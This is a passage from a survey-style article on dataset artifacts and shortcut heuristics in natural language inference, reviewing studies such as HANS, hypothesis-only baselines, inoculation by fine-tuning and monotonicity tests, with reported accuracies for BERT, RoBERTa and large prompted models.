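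Pretrained models lose less accuracy on the same hard pairs. Liu and colleagues found that BERT scored 90.5% on the whole SNLI test set and 80.3% on the hard pairs, while RoBERTa scored 91.7% and 82.7%. Since about two-thirds of the test set is easy, RoBERTa must have scored about 96% on the easy part. Liu and colleagues also built an even harder set, in which every strong giveaway phrase points to a wrong label. BERT scored 71.2% on it and RoBERTa 75.8%, but both scored above 98% on pairs where every such phrase points to the right label.

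A model that used only the cues fastText uses would score zero on the hard pairs, because fastText got all of them wrong. Artifacts alone therefore cannot explain a score above 80% on them. The drop of 10 to 25 points is still large, but it may have other causes. Doubtful labels and difficult inferences are probably more common among pairs whose wording is unusual for their label.

The hard pairs also contain artifacts. If a researcher removes all contradictions containing "no", the remaining sentences with "no" are all entailed or neutral, so the word then predicts those labels.

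### Available cues and used cues

A hypothesis-only score of 67% shows that a model could label two-thirds of SNLI from artifacts, but not that any particular model does, since a reader who compares both sentences carefully would also label those pairs correctly. For example, "Nobody is in a pool" contradicts a caption about a boy in a pool, so a model that compares the sentences gives the same answer as one that relies on the word "nobody".

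To tell the two apart, a researcher can keep the hypothesis and change the premise so that the correct label changes. A model that ignores the premise will give the same answer both times, so it cannot be right both times. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) ran this test on ELECTRA-Small, a small pretrained network, after ordinary training on SNLI. The test used 468 SNLI hypotheses that contained strong giveaway phrases.

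The small model was right about both premises for 63.5% of the hypotheses, so it must have used the premise in most cases. Its accuracy over all the items was 81.6%, which implies that it was right about exactly one premise in nearly all the remaining cases. This would happen if it followed the hypothesis and ignored the change in the premise, although some of the rewritten premises may just have been harder. On this evidence, the model relied on the hypothesis in at most about a third of cases, and the hypotheses tested were chosen for their strong cues.

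Attestation bias can also lead a large prompted model to answer from the hypothesis alone, but this bias comes from pretraining, not from how workers wrote a dataset.

### Shuffled words and missing nouns

Other audits keep both sentences but damage them. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled versions of each test pair, moving every word in both sentences from its original position. One premise became "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily". The hypothesis, about boats near bars, was shuffled too, but RoBERTa, which had been trained on normal MNLI sentences, still labelled the pair "entailment".

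In this study, when RoBERTa had labelled the original pair correctly, it also labelled an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly. A model that ignored word order completely would score 100%. InferSent, a model from before BERT, scored 84.2%, so the pretrained model was more sensitive to word order. The study's best-known figure is that RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of MNLI pairs. This is less informative, because a program that guessed at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

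Two experts in NLI labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and got 58.1% and 37.8% right. Sinha and colleagues contrast these scores with RoBERTa's, but they had picked only pairs that RoBERTa got right, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

Part of RoBERTa's tolerance comes from the dataset. When both sentences contain "boats", "bars" and "restaurants", the pair could mean few things. On the first round of ANLI, the average for correctly labelled pairs was 39.2%, not far above chance.

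RoBERTa can also learn to treat shuffled sentences differently. When Sinha and colleagues trained it to be as unsure as possible about them, the share of MNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on normal pairs. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2023) shows that training models to mark shuffled sentences as invalid also makes them more sensitive to word order. These results favour the explanation that ordinary NLI training gives a model no reason to reject scrambled text.

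Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, deleted whole classes of words. BERT scored 83.7% on MNLI with intact sentences. Without nouns, the results were:

| Nouns deleted from | BERT's accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|
| neither part | 83.7% |
| training pairs only | 80.7% |
| test pairs only | 69.8% |
| both | 73.4% |

Talman and colleagues argue that sentences without nouns make little sense, and conclude that BERT uses cues other than meaning to label them. Lappin bases his view that BERT matches surface patterns partly on this study. But sentences without nouns can keep a good deal of meaning. In one pair that BERT labelled correctly, the premise had become "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a". A person could guess "contradiction" too, from "not all" and "every".

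The small drop in accuracy when nouns are deleted only from the training data is even weaker evidence for shortcuts. BERT had already encountered those nouns in pretraining, so it may have learned the task from sentence pairs without nouns and then used what it had learned about the nouns in pretraining. Talman and colleagues mention knowledge from pretraining as a possible cause.

Damaging the sentences lowers scores more on ANLI than on MNLI. Deleting the nouns from ANLI's first test round lowered RoBERTa's score from 73.8% to 43.7%, and shuffling the words lowered it to 35.5%. A model that scores well on damaged MNLI sentences can therefore still depend on nouns and word order when the sentence pairs require them.

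### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Artifacts differ between datasets, so a model that relies on them should do worse on a dataset it hasn't trained on. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on SNLI, on MultiNLI or on both, and tested them on those datasets and on SICK, a collection of about 10,000 pairs that a program built from captions. These are the results for BERT:

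| Training data | SNLI test | MultiNLI test | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI | 80.4 | 84.0 | 55.0 |
| Both | 90.6 | – | 59.1 |

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compare a model's score on a new dataset with its score on the dataset it was trained on. By that measure, BERT loses 14.9 points going from SNLI to MultiNLI but only 3.6 going the other way. This mixes the effect of unfamiliar data with a difference in difficulty, since MultiNLI is harder for all models. Measured against a BERT model trained on the target dataset, the losses are similar, at 8.5 and 10.0 points.

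When trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, the five older models lost more accuracy than BERT. They scored between 55.7% and 64.2%, while BERT scored 75.5%. BERT's gains from pretraining were useful beyond the dataset it was tuned on.

On SICK, BERT did about as well as a program that always gives the most common label. This may not be a complete failure to generalise, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis note that SICK uses a narrower notion of contradiction than SNLI does, closer to the logical one. A model that has learned from SNLI to assume that two captions describe one scene will answer "contradiction" where SICK's label is "neutral". Without a breakdown of the errors by label, the SICK result doesn't show whether the low score comes from poor inference or from a different definition of the task.

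### Data written by language models

Language models can now write NLI data far more cheaply than crowd workers, but their data has artifacts too. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B captions from SNLI and the instructions its crowd workers had received. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 72% on the human-written hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's.

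Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. But GPT-4's hypotheses were repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. In Proebsting and Poliak's longer study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), ten words were enough to label more than 60% of each model's hypotheses correctly, whereas on SNLI ten words did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

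The models' hypotheses also contain patterns similar to those in hypotheses written by people. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on SNLI itself. All three models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak used their raw output, so newer models with filtering may produce better data. Still, a developer who trains or tests a model on such data without checking it could get a very high score that requires little inference.

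### Training the artifacts away

The simplest remedy is to delete training pairs that contain giveaway phrases. Liu and colleagues tried this with ESIM, which predates BERT. Removing every SNLI pair with a phrase that predicted one label more than 80% of the time cut the training set by about a third. Accuracy on their harsh test set rose from 68.2% to 70.9%, but accuracy on the whole test set fell from 87.6% to 86.2%. With the threshold at 50%, only 4% of the training pairs were left and overall accuracy fell to 65.3%. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting such pairs also deletes examples of real inference, since "animal" is a giveaway for entailment partly because dogs are animals.

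A product of experts keeps all the pairs. The researcher first trains a hypothesis-only model, then trains the main model. During this second step, the two models' probabilities for each label are multiplied, and the error is computed from the product. When the hypothesis-only model is confident and correct, the error is small, so the main model learns little from that pair. It learns more from pairs that can't be labeled from the hypothesis alone.

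*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses a simplified version of the method that only reweights the training pairs. If the hypothesis-only model's highest label probability is c, the pair gets a weight of about 1/c^1.5. A pair with c = 0.95 gets a weight of 1.1, and one with c = 0.4 gets 4.0. Unlike the full method, this version gives a pair a low weight whenever the hypothesis-only model is confident, even if that model is wrong, so it also plays down the counterexamples that would best correct a shortcut.

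The gains were small. ELECTRA-Small's accuracy on SNLI went from 89.3% to 89.1%, and its agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. Even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter was right, which was 45.8% of the time according to Mathew's table of results. By this measure, ordinary training had left only about four points of excess agreement to remove. (Mathew elsewhere gives 57.7% for the hypothesis-only model, but two models that are right 57.7% and 89.1% of the time must agree on at least 46.8% of the pairs.)

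Román Jaimes reported a larger gain from adding counterexamples. GPT-5 mini made small edits to SNLI premises that changed the label but left the hypothesis the same. In one edit, a dog that had jumped to catch a toy swam underwater to catch it instead. Two language models checked each edit, and Román Jaimes kept only those that both approved. The new training set combined 14,631 edited pairs, their originals, and an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs newly sampled for each pass through the data.

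After this training, ELECTRA-Small was right about both premises for 81.0% of the test hypotheses, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell by one point, to 88.4%. When the training data left out the ordinary pairs, that accuracy fell to 84.1%.

The improvement is well beyond the margin of error for 468 hypotheses, as the training-gap explanation predicts. But GPT-5 mini wrote the edited premises for both training and testing, and Román Jaimes used the same ranking to choose the giveaway phrases for both. The model may have learned to discount a short list of phrases, or to recognise GPT-5 mini's style of editing. A test with new phrases and premises written by people would show whether it had learned to compare the premise and hypothesis more generally.

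## Constructed sentences that test grammar and word order

Models can exploit giveaway words in the hypothesis alone, but they can also take shortcuts that use both sentences, such as answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set in which this shortcut is wrong half the time.

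### Three heuristics and thirty templates

HANS targets three rules of thumb, or heuristics. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any complete phrase or clause that it contains. Each heuristic gives wrong answers on some simple sentences:

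| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | MNLI pairs that support it | MNLI pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

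The counts come from MNLI's training data, and those for lexical overlap include the pairs in the other two rows. A model that answered "entailment" to every full-overlap pair would be right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a separate rule about negation and still use the heuristic for all other pairs.

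For each of the three heuristics, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the heuristic gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with 1,000 different sets of words, which made 30,000 pairs. The vocabulary is small and plain, with nouns such as "doctor", "actor" and "judge" and verbs such as "see", "help" and "advise". Every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs used with it, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just for being absurd, like "The book read the student".

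Some templates depend on how a particular verb behaves. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could learn this only from examples in which a whole clause follows "believed". So McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each pattern the template needs. They also merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, "non-entailment", because readers could reasonably disagree about which of the two applies to a pair such as "The judge helped the actor" and "The actor helped the judge".

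People also make mistakes on HANS. After McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 Mechanical Turk workers for missing easy control questions, the remaining 95 averaged 76%. Three linguists averaged 97%. Some of the sentences are easy to misread, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", which seems at first to be about actors presenting doctors. But the workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). If they had been following the heuristics, nearly all their errors would have been on the non-entailed pairs.

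### BERT's results

BERT made nearly all its HANS errors on the non-entailed pairs. After fine-tuning on MNLI, where it scored 84%, it was right on 95 to 99% of the entailed HANS pairs. On the non-entailed pairs, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, where guessing would give 50%. Its average over all of HANS was about 55%, close to what a program would get by always answering "entailment". Because an overall score near 50% can hide such a large gap between the two labels, the separate scores for each label are more informative.

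BERT did not apply the heuristics to every sentence. It scored 39% on pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", where the first sentence does not entail the second. But it scored 0% on subject-object swaps, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". In sentences with "if" or "unless", it correctly judged about half the time that the clause after that word need not be true, but it was never correct about the main clause, which need not be true either.

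Three older models did no better overall. One of them, SPINN, received each sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input but scored only 2%, 6% and 11% on the three kinds of non-entailed pairs. A model can evidently receive a sentence's structure and not use it to judge entailment.

### Whether BERT lacked the knowledge

BERT can probably identify the subject of a sentence, even when it wrongly judges that "The senators mentioned the artist" entails "The artist mentioned the senators". Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, tested whether the pretrained model prefers the verb form that agrees with the subject, which requires distinguishing the subject from the other nouns. BERT did very well, even on nonsense sentences made by replacing the original words with random words of the same grammatical type. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) extended the test to more languages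 and kinds of agreement, and found that performance declined only slightly when the agreeing words were far apart or had distracting nouns nearby.

McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that fine-tuning on MNLI, which is far smaller than BERT's pretraining data, erased this ability. They think BERT could probably tell subjects from objects but had not learned from MNLI that the difference matters for inference. The agreement tests support only part of this explanation. They show that the pretrained network can find a subject, but choosing between "is" and "are" doesn't require working out who did what to whom.

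Retraining gives more direct evidence that BERT's failure on HANS did not come from an inability to learn word order. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new sentence pairs built from the HANS templates to MNLI's training data. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. The model that ignores word order still scored only 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, because no training can teach it to tell "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor".

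The perfect score has another possible explanation, which is that BERT memorized the thirty templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues trained it again with some templates left out and tested it on those. In the cases below, they left out both the entailed and the non-entailed version of a construction. The figures are BERT's accuracy before and after the extra training:

| Construction left out | Not entailed | Entailed |
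|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "behind the manager" | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clauses, such as "who the tourists saw" | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| "Probably" (not entailed), "certainly" (entailed) | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| "Said that" (not entailed), "remembered that" (entailed) | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
| "Unless" (not entailed), "because" (entailed) | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |

The row for adverbs is the most impressive because the added examples did not include this construction. BERT must have learned the difference between "probably" and "certainly" in pretraining or from MNLI, and the extra training led it to use that difference here. In the last row, BERT's perfect score on "unless" means little, since it had switched from one blanket answer to another and gave almost the same answer for "because". Similarly, when all the passive sentences in the added data were labeled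 "non-entailment", BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons from an older test set, such as a cat that "is not more nasty than" a dog. HANS doesn't contain this construction. The extra training raised accuracy on the short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but only from 26% to 33% on the long ones. BERT had therefore learned something that applied beyond the templates, but much less than the general rule.

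### Inoculation by fine-tuning

The reasoning behind this experiment applies to any challenge set. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned it into a general method, named after vaccination because the model gets a small dose of the material that defeats it. The researcher takes a model trained on an ordinary dataset, continues its training on a few challenge examples, and tests it again on both kinds of data. If A is accuracy before the extra training and A′ is accuracy after it, the share of the gap that the training closes is

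(A′ on challenge set − A on challenge set) / (A on original set − A on challenge set).

For example, a model that scores 80% on the original test and 50% on the challenge set has a gap of 30 points. If it reaches 77% on the challenge set after the extra training, it has closed 90% of the gap.

If the extra training closes the gap and accuracy on the original test stays high, the model could learn the right answers, but its first training set lacked the examples it needed. If neither score changes, the model itself probably has a limitation. Sometimes the extra training lowers accuracy on the original test, which suggests that the two datasets conflict, for instance because one contains artifacts that the other doesn't.

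Liu, Schwartz and Smith tried the method on MNLI pairs that other researchers had altered to mislead models. In one set every hypothesis ended with "and true is true", and in another with "and false is not true". The older model ESIM closed over 90% of the gap on both after extra training on 100 examples. Extra training hardly helped on misspelled sentences.

A set of arithmetic problems exposed a weakness in inoculation. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but its accuracy on MNLI fell substantially. It is unlikely that the network learned arithmetic from so few sentences. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules were enough to score above 80% on this set. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. Recovery after inoculation can therefore mean that the model has learned patterns created by the way the researchers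 built the challenge set. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for RoBERTa on statements about tables, where 100 to 300 altered examples improved its answers to such examples but lowered its accuracy on the original tests.

HANS is open to the same objection, since its sentences are short and come from few templates. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT and RoBERTa directly on HANS, and all the models quickly reached 100%. They learned far more slowly on PAWS, a set of reworded questions in which swapping two words can change the meaning, as in "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" After nearly 12,000 examples, they still had difficulty reaching 90%. The tests with withheld templates are therefore better evidence about BERT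 than the perfect score after full retraining.

### A hundred training runs

McCoy and colleagues' first results came from one fine-tuned copy of BERT. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned a hundred copies on MNLI. All of them started from the same pretrained weights. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the small output layer. On MNLI they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs of HANS they were very different:

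| Construction | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Phrases such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clauses | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunctions | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Each copy's score is based on about 1,000 pairs, so the random choice of test sentences can explain only about three points of these differences. The original study's 0% on subject-object swaps happened to be unusually low, but its failure on passives was typical. BERT can learn from MNLI to handle swaps, since some copies got most of them right. MNLI seems to be consistent with more than one rule, and chance differences in training determine which one a copy learns.

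The copies may fall into distinct types. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study by Juneja and colleagues that grouped the hundred copies by how easily one copy's weights could be changed into another's without error rising along the way. The groups essentially matched the split between copies that did fairly well on lexical overlap and copies that failed. This suggests that the copies had settled on different solutions, rather than being at different stages on the way to the same one.

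### The role of rare counterexamples

Tu and colleagues found that BERT without pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS after training on MNLI. With pretraining, BERT-base scored 62.5% and BERT-large 71.4%, while RoBERTa-base scored 74.1% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%. All the models were trained on the same NLI examples, so pretraining must have made the difference, either by supplying knowledge of grammar or by helping the models learn more from each example.

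Their explanation is that pretrained models can learn from the few training pairs that contradict the shortcut. They counted 727 such pairs in MNLI, fewer than one in 500. (The original HANS study found 261 and a later one 241, so the three must have matched words differently.) To test this, Tu and colleagues sorted MNLI's non-entailed pairs by how many words the two sentences share, and removed those with the most overlap. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more, and most of the pretrained models were close to chance once 6.4% of the training data, about 25,000 pairs, was gone. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not lower accuracy. Because they removed far more than 727 pairs, the experiment shows that high-overlap counterexamples matter in general, but not that the 727 alone explain the models' accuracy.

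These pairs also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. McCoy and colleagues had stopped after three, the usual number, which partly explains why their BERT scored so low on HANS.

In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) instead strengthened the overlap heuristic in a larger model, Llama-2 7B, by fine-tuning it on MNLI and then on artificial data in which every entailed pair had full word overlap and no other pair did. Its accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs dropped towards zero. Ordinary model-written data did not have this effect consistently. About 92% of its full-overlap pairs were entailments, against 90% in MNLI, so full overlap was hardly a better sign of entailment than before. Together with the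 retraining of BERT, this result strongly supports the training-gap explanation, because a small part of the fine-tuning data can determine whether the same pretrained weights lead to a model that follows the heuristic or resists it.

### Larger and later models

Prompted models are not fine-tuned on MNLI, so they avoid its gaps, but they can have biases of their own. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed at chance on HANS no matter how many solved examples it saw. Megatron-Turing, with 530 billion, scored 70.2% with two examples, and 78.6% with more examples and a correction for its preference for one answer.

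After such a correction, Megatron-Turing got 97.5% of the subject-object swaps and 94.7% of the non-entailed passives right. It got only 46% right when the first sentence was like "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" and the second, which it entails, was like "The secretaries saw the actors". This is surprising because a model that relied on word overlap would do well on such pairs. Solved examples in the prompt helped more when they used the same construction as the test sentence, so a prompt can teach a model the templates much as fine-tuning does.

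Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, avoided this problem by taking their eight solved examples from MNLI. They tested each model on 100 HANS pairs for each heuristic and label, so differences of less than ten points or so mean little. The table gives some of their results, with the BERT of the original HANS study for comparison:

| Model | Entailed, average | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
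|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 97% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 94% | 99% | 78% | 27% |
| PaLM, 540B | 98% | 97% | 57% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM, 540B | 100% | 78% | 36% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92% | 99% | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 97% | 94% | 48% | 49% |

By 2023, large models had mostly overcome the lexical overlap heuristic, the one that depends most on word order. They still often accepted a clause as true because it appeared in the premise, even after "if" or "unless". Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with further training on instructions, did worse than PaLM on all three kinds of non-entailed pairs, so size doesn't explain the differences between models.

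Asking the models to reason in writing often lowered their scores. GPT-3.5's score on the non-entailed constituent pairs fell from 74% to 35%. The prompt may have caused this, because its worked examples named the subject, verb and object of each sentence and then gave the answer. In "If the artist slept, the actor ran", the artist is the subject of "slept", as in the hypothesis "The artist slept", so a model that only compares these roles will answer "yes". The result is weak evidence about current models, which learn to reason in training and don't have to follow the format of these examples.

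Madaan and colleagues found that larger Llama 3.1 and Mistral models outperformed smaller ones on HANS, as on the other datasets. The team also trained two models from scratch. The 70-billion-parameter model improved on HANS, though less steadily than on MNLI (Kendall's τ of 0.57), while the 8-billion-parameter model stayed at chance (τ of 0.32). The solved examples in these tests came from HANS itself, so part of the success may reflect familiarity with its templates.

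Researchers still use HANS to test small models. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 52.4% on HANS after ordinary training, and 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. A program then searched the training data for shortcuts, and a product of experts reduced their influence. This raised the two scores to 63.8% and 54.3% but lowered the MNLI score by about a point. The 54.3% is an average over only three runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points, so the instability that McCoy, Min and Linzen found remains.

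The developers of the strongest models of 2026 do not appear to have published HANS scores. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) provides the nearest recent evidence, from a test that deleted the nouns from MNLI pairs. Fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy, GPT-4o 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. The prompted models therefore depended more on the deleted nouns than RoBERTa did, but this is weak evidence of how well they handle grammar. HANS has been public since 2019, so a fair test of a current model's grammar would need new templates.

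## Constructed sentences that test word meaning, negation and presupposition

HANS tests word order by rearranging the words of the premise. To test word meaning, researchers replace only one word of the premise, so the label depends on how the two words are related. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) built 8,193 sentence pairs this way from SNLI.

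### Replacing a single word

Glockner and colleagues took premises from SNLI's training data. To make an entailment, they substituted a synonym or hypernym, changing "A little girl is very sad" to "A little girl is very unhappy". To make a contradiction, they substituted an antonym or another member of the same category, such as "electric guitar" for "saxophone". Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data, so a model could not fail just because it had never seen a word. Three Mechanical Turk workers checked each pair. Glockner and colleagues estimate that people would score 94.1% on the new pairs and 87.7% on SNLI, so the new pairs should be easier.

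Models from before BERT did much worse on the new pairs. ESIM scored 87.9% on SNLI but 65.6% on the new pairs, and Decomposable Attention fell from 84.7% to 51.9%. Since 87% of the new pairs are contradictions, always answering "contradiction" would have scored higher than either model.

ESIM did well only on word pairs that appeared in its training data. It scored 96.1% on colours, which are common in captions, but 25.4% on countries and 3.3% on planets. Its accuracy was 40.2% on pairs that SNLI's training data never used in a contradiction, 70.6% on pairs with one to four such examples, and 98.5% on pairs with a hundred or more. ESIM had learned that specific words, such as red and blue, exclude each other, but had not learned the general rule that two members of a category usually do.

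These models also had some pretraining, since they started from GloVe, a collection of word vectors computed from which words occur near each other in large amounts of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "Mexico" and "Peru" look almost like synonyms. Decomposable Attention got pairs of contradictory words wrong more often when their vectors were more similar.

BERT's pretraining helped far more. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) reports 92.2% for BERT-base and 94.2% for BERT-large, about the estimated human score. *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives separate results for each label. BERT got 98% of the entailments and 93% of the contradictions right, so it was not just answering "contradiction". It also beat KIM, which got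 79% of the contradictions right. KIM is a version of ESIM that can look up words in WordNet, a hand-made database of synonyms, antonyms and hypernyms. BERT recognised, for example, that "sun-lit" excludes "moon-lit", a pair missing from WordNet.

The test reveals little about hypernyms, because nearly all its entailments are paraphrases. Li and colleagues found that just 32 of 982 pairs have an entailment that holds in only one direction. When they swapped premise and hypothesis in those 32, BERT gave 31 fewer "entailment" answers, as it should, while ESIM gave only 8 fewer. BERT seems to have learned which of two words is more general, but 32 pairs are too few to be sure.

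### Hypernyms under "not"

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, built a larger test of hypernyms, with and without negation. For their dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), they picked a sentence from SNLI, chose a noun in it, and used WordNet to find a more general or more specific noun that also occurs in SNLI. One of the sentences was "The three children are not holding plants". Replacing "plants" with "flowers" gave a second sentence, and the two sentences gave two test pairs:

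| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The three children are not holding plants. | The three children are not holding flowers. | entailment |
| The three children are not holding flowers. | The three children are not holding plants. | neutral |

Without "not", the labels would be reversed. MoNLI has 1,202 pairs in which "not" applies to the replaced noun and 1,476 in which nothing reverses the entailment. Half the pairs in each part are entailments and half are neutral.

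Geiger and colleagues first tested models trained on SNLI. They then gave the same models extra training on some of the negated pairs and tested them on the rest:

| Model | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | SNLI after extra training | MoNLI with "not" after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
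| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

A model that hadn't learned how flowers and plants are related would have scored near 50% by chance. BERT scored 2.2%, which suggests to Geiger and colleagues that it had learned the relation but applied it as if "not" were absent.

SNLI has few examples that could have trained BERT to do otherwise, since only 38 of its pairs have a negation in both sentences. MNLI has about 18,000 such pairs, but adding it to the training data hardly changed the results. Most of those pairs probably don't involve a reversed entailment, and may repeat a negation while changing something else in the sentence.

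The extra training used inoculation by fine-tuning, with the added precaution that no word replaced in the test pairs was also replaced in the training pairs. For example, BERT might train on pairs that replace "person" and "instrument", then be tested on pairs that replace "dog" and "building". It scored 90.0% on the test pairs and lost almost no accuracy on SNLI, as the training-gap explanation predicts. However, the test set is narrow, with 200 pairs built around six nouns, and "dog" and "building" account for 152 of them.

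### What pretraining contributed

Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT on the negated pairs without any SNLI training. It scored 96.7% on the held-out words. When they also replaced the pretrained weights with random ones, it scored 62.3%. They attribute the part of this score above 50% to artifacts in their dataset.

When BERT scored 96.7%, it had never seen an NLI label for a sentence pair about dogs and poodles, so it must have learned in pretraining which word is more general. GloVe's vectors were also enough to provide this information. ESIM scored 98.0% with them and no SNLI training, and 35.5% without them.

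The ablation is weaker evidence about negation. Every extra training pair contained "not", so a model trained only on those pairs could ignore the word and succeed by learning that a hypothesis follows if its noun is more specific. The better evidence that BERT learned a rule about "not" is that its score on negated pairs rose from 2.2% to 90.0% while its SNLI score stayed the same. If it had reversed its answers everywhere, it would have failed on the many SNLI entailments that replace a word with a more general one. Retesting BERT on the MoNLI pairs without "not" after the extra training would be more direct.

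These results suggest that models learn the relations between words during pretraining, and learn how negation affects those relations from the labelled pairs.

### Other words that reverse an entailment

Many expressions besides "not" are downward monotone, including "few", "without", "hardly ever" and "if". *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) covers them in the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED). A program marked the part of a sentence where the direction of entailment was known, and workers rewrote that part to make it more specific. For example, "Tom hardly ever listens to music" entails "Tom hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll". Three more workers judged each pair, and Yanaka and colleagues considered only pairs on which all three agreed with the logical label. They added examples from linguistics papers and older test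 sets, bringing the total to 5,382 pairs.

After training on MNLI, BERT scored 82.7% on upward inferences and 22.8% on downward ones. Always answering "not entailed" would have scored 37% on the downward inferences, and always answering "entailed" would have scored 63%, so BERT must have been getting the direction wrong, as it did on MoNLI. Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences in MNLI's training set, which helps explain why training on MNLI didn't help with MoNLI either.

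Adding about 36,000 computer-generated monotonicity examples, most of them downward, raised BERT's score on downward inferences to 70.3% and lowered its score on upward ones to 76.0%.

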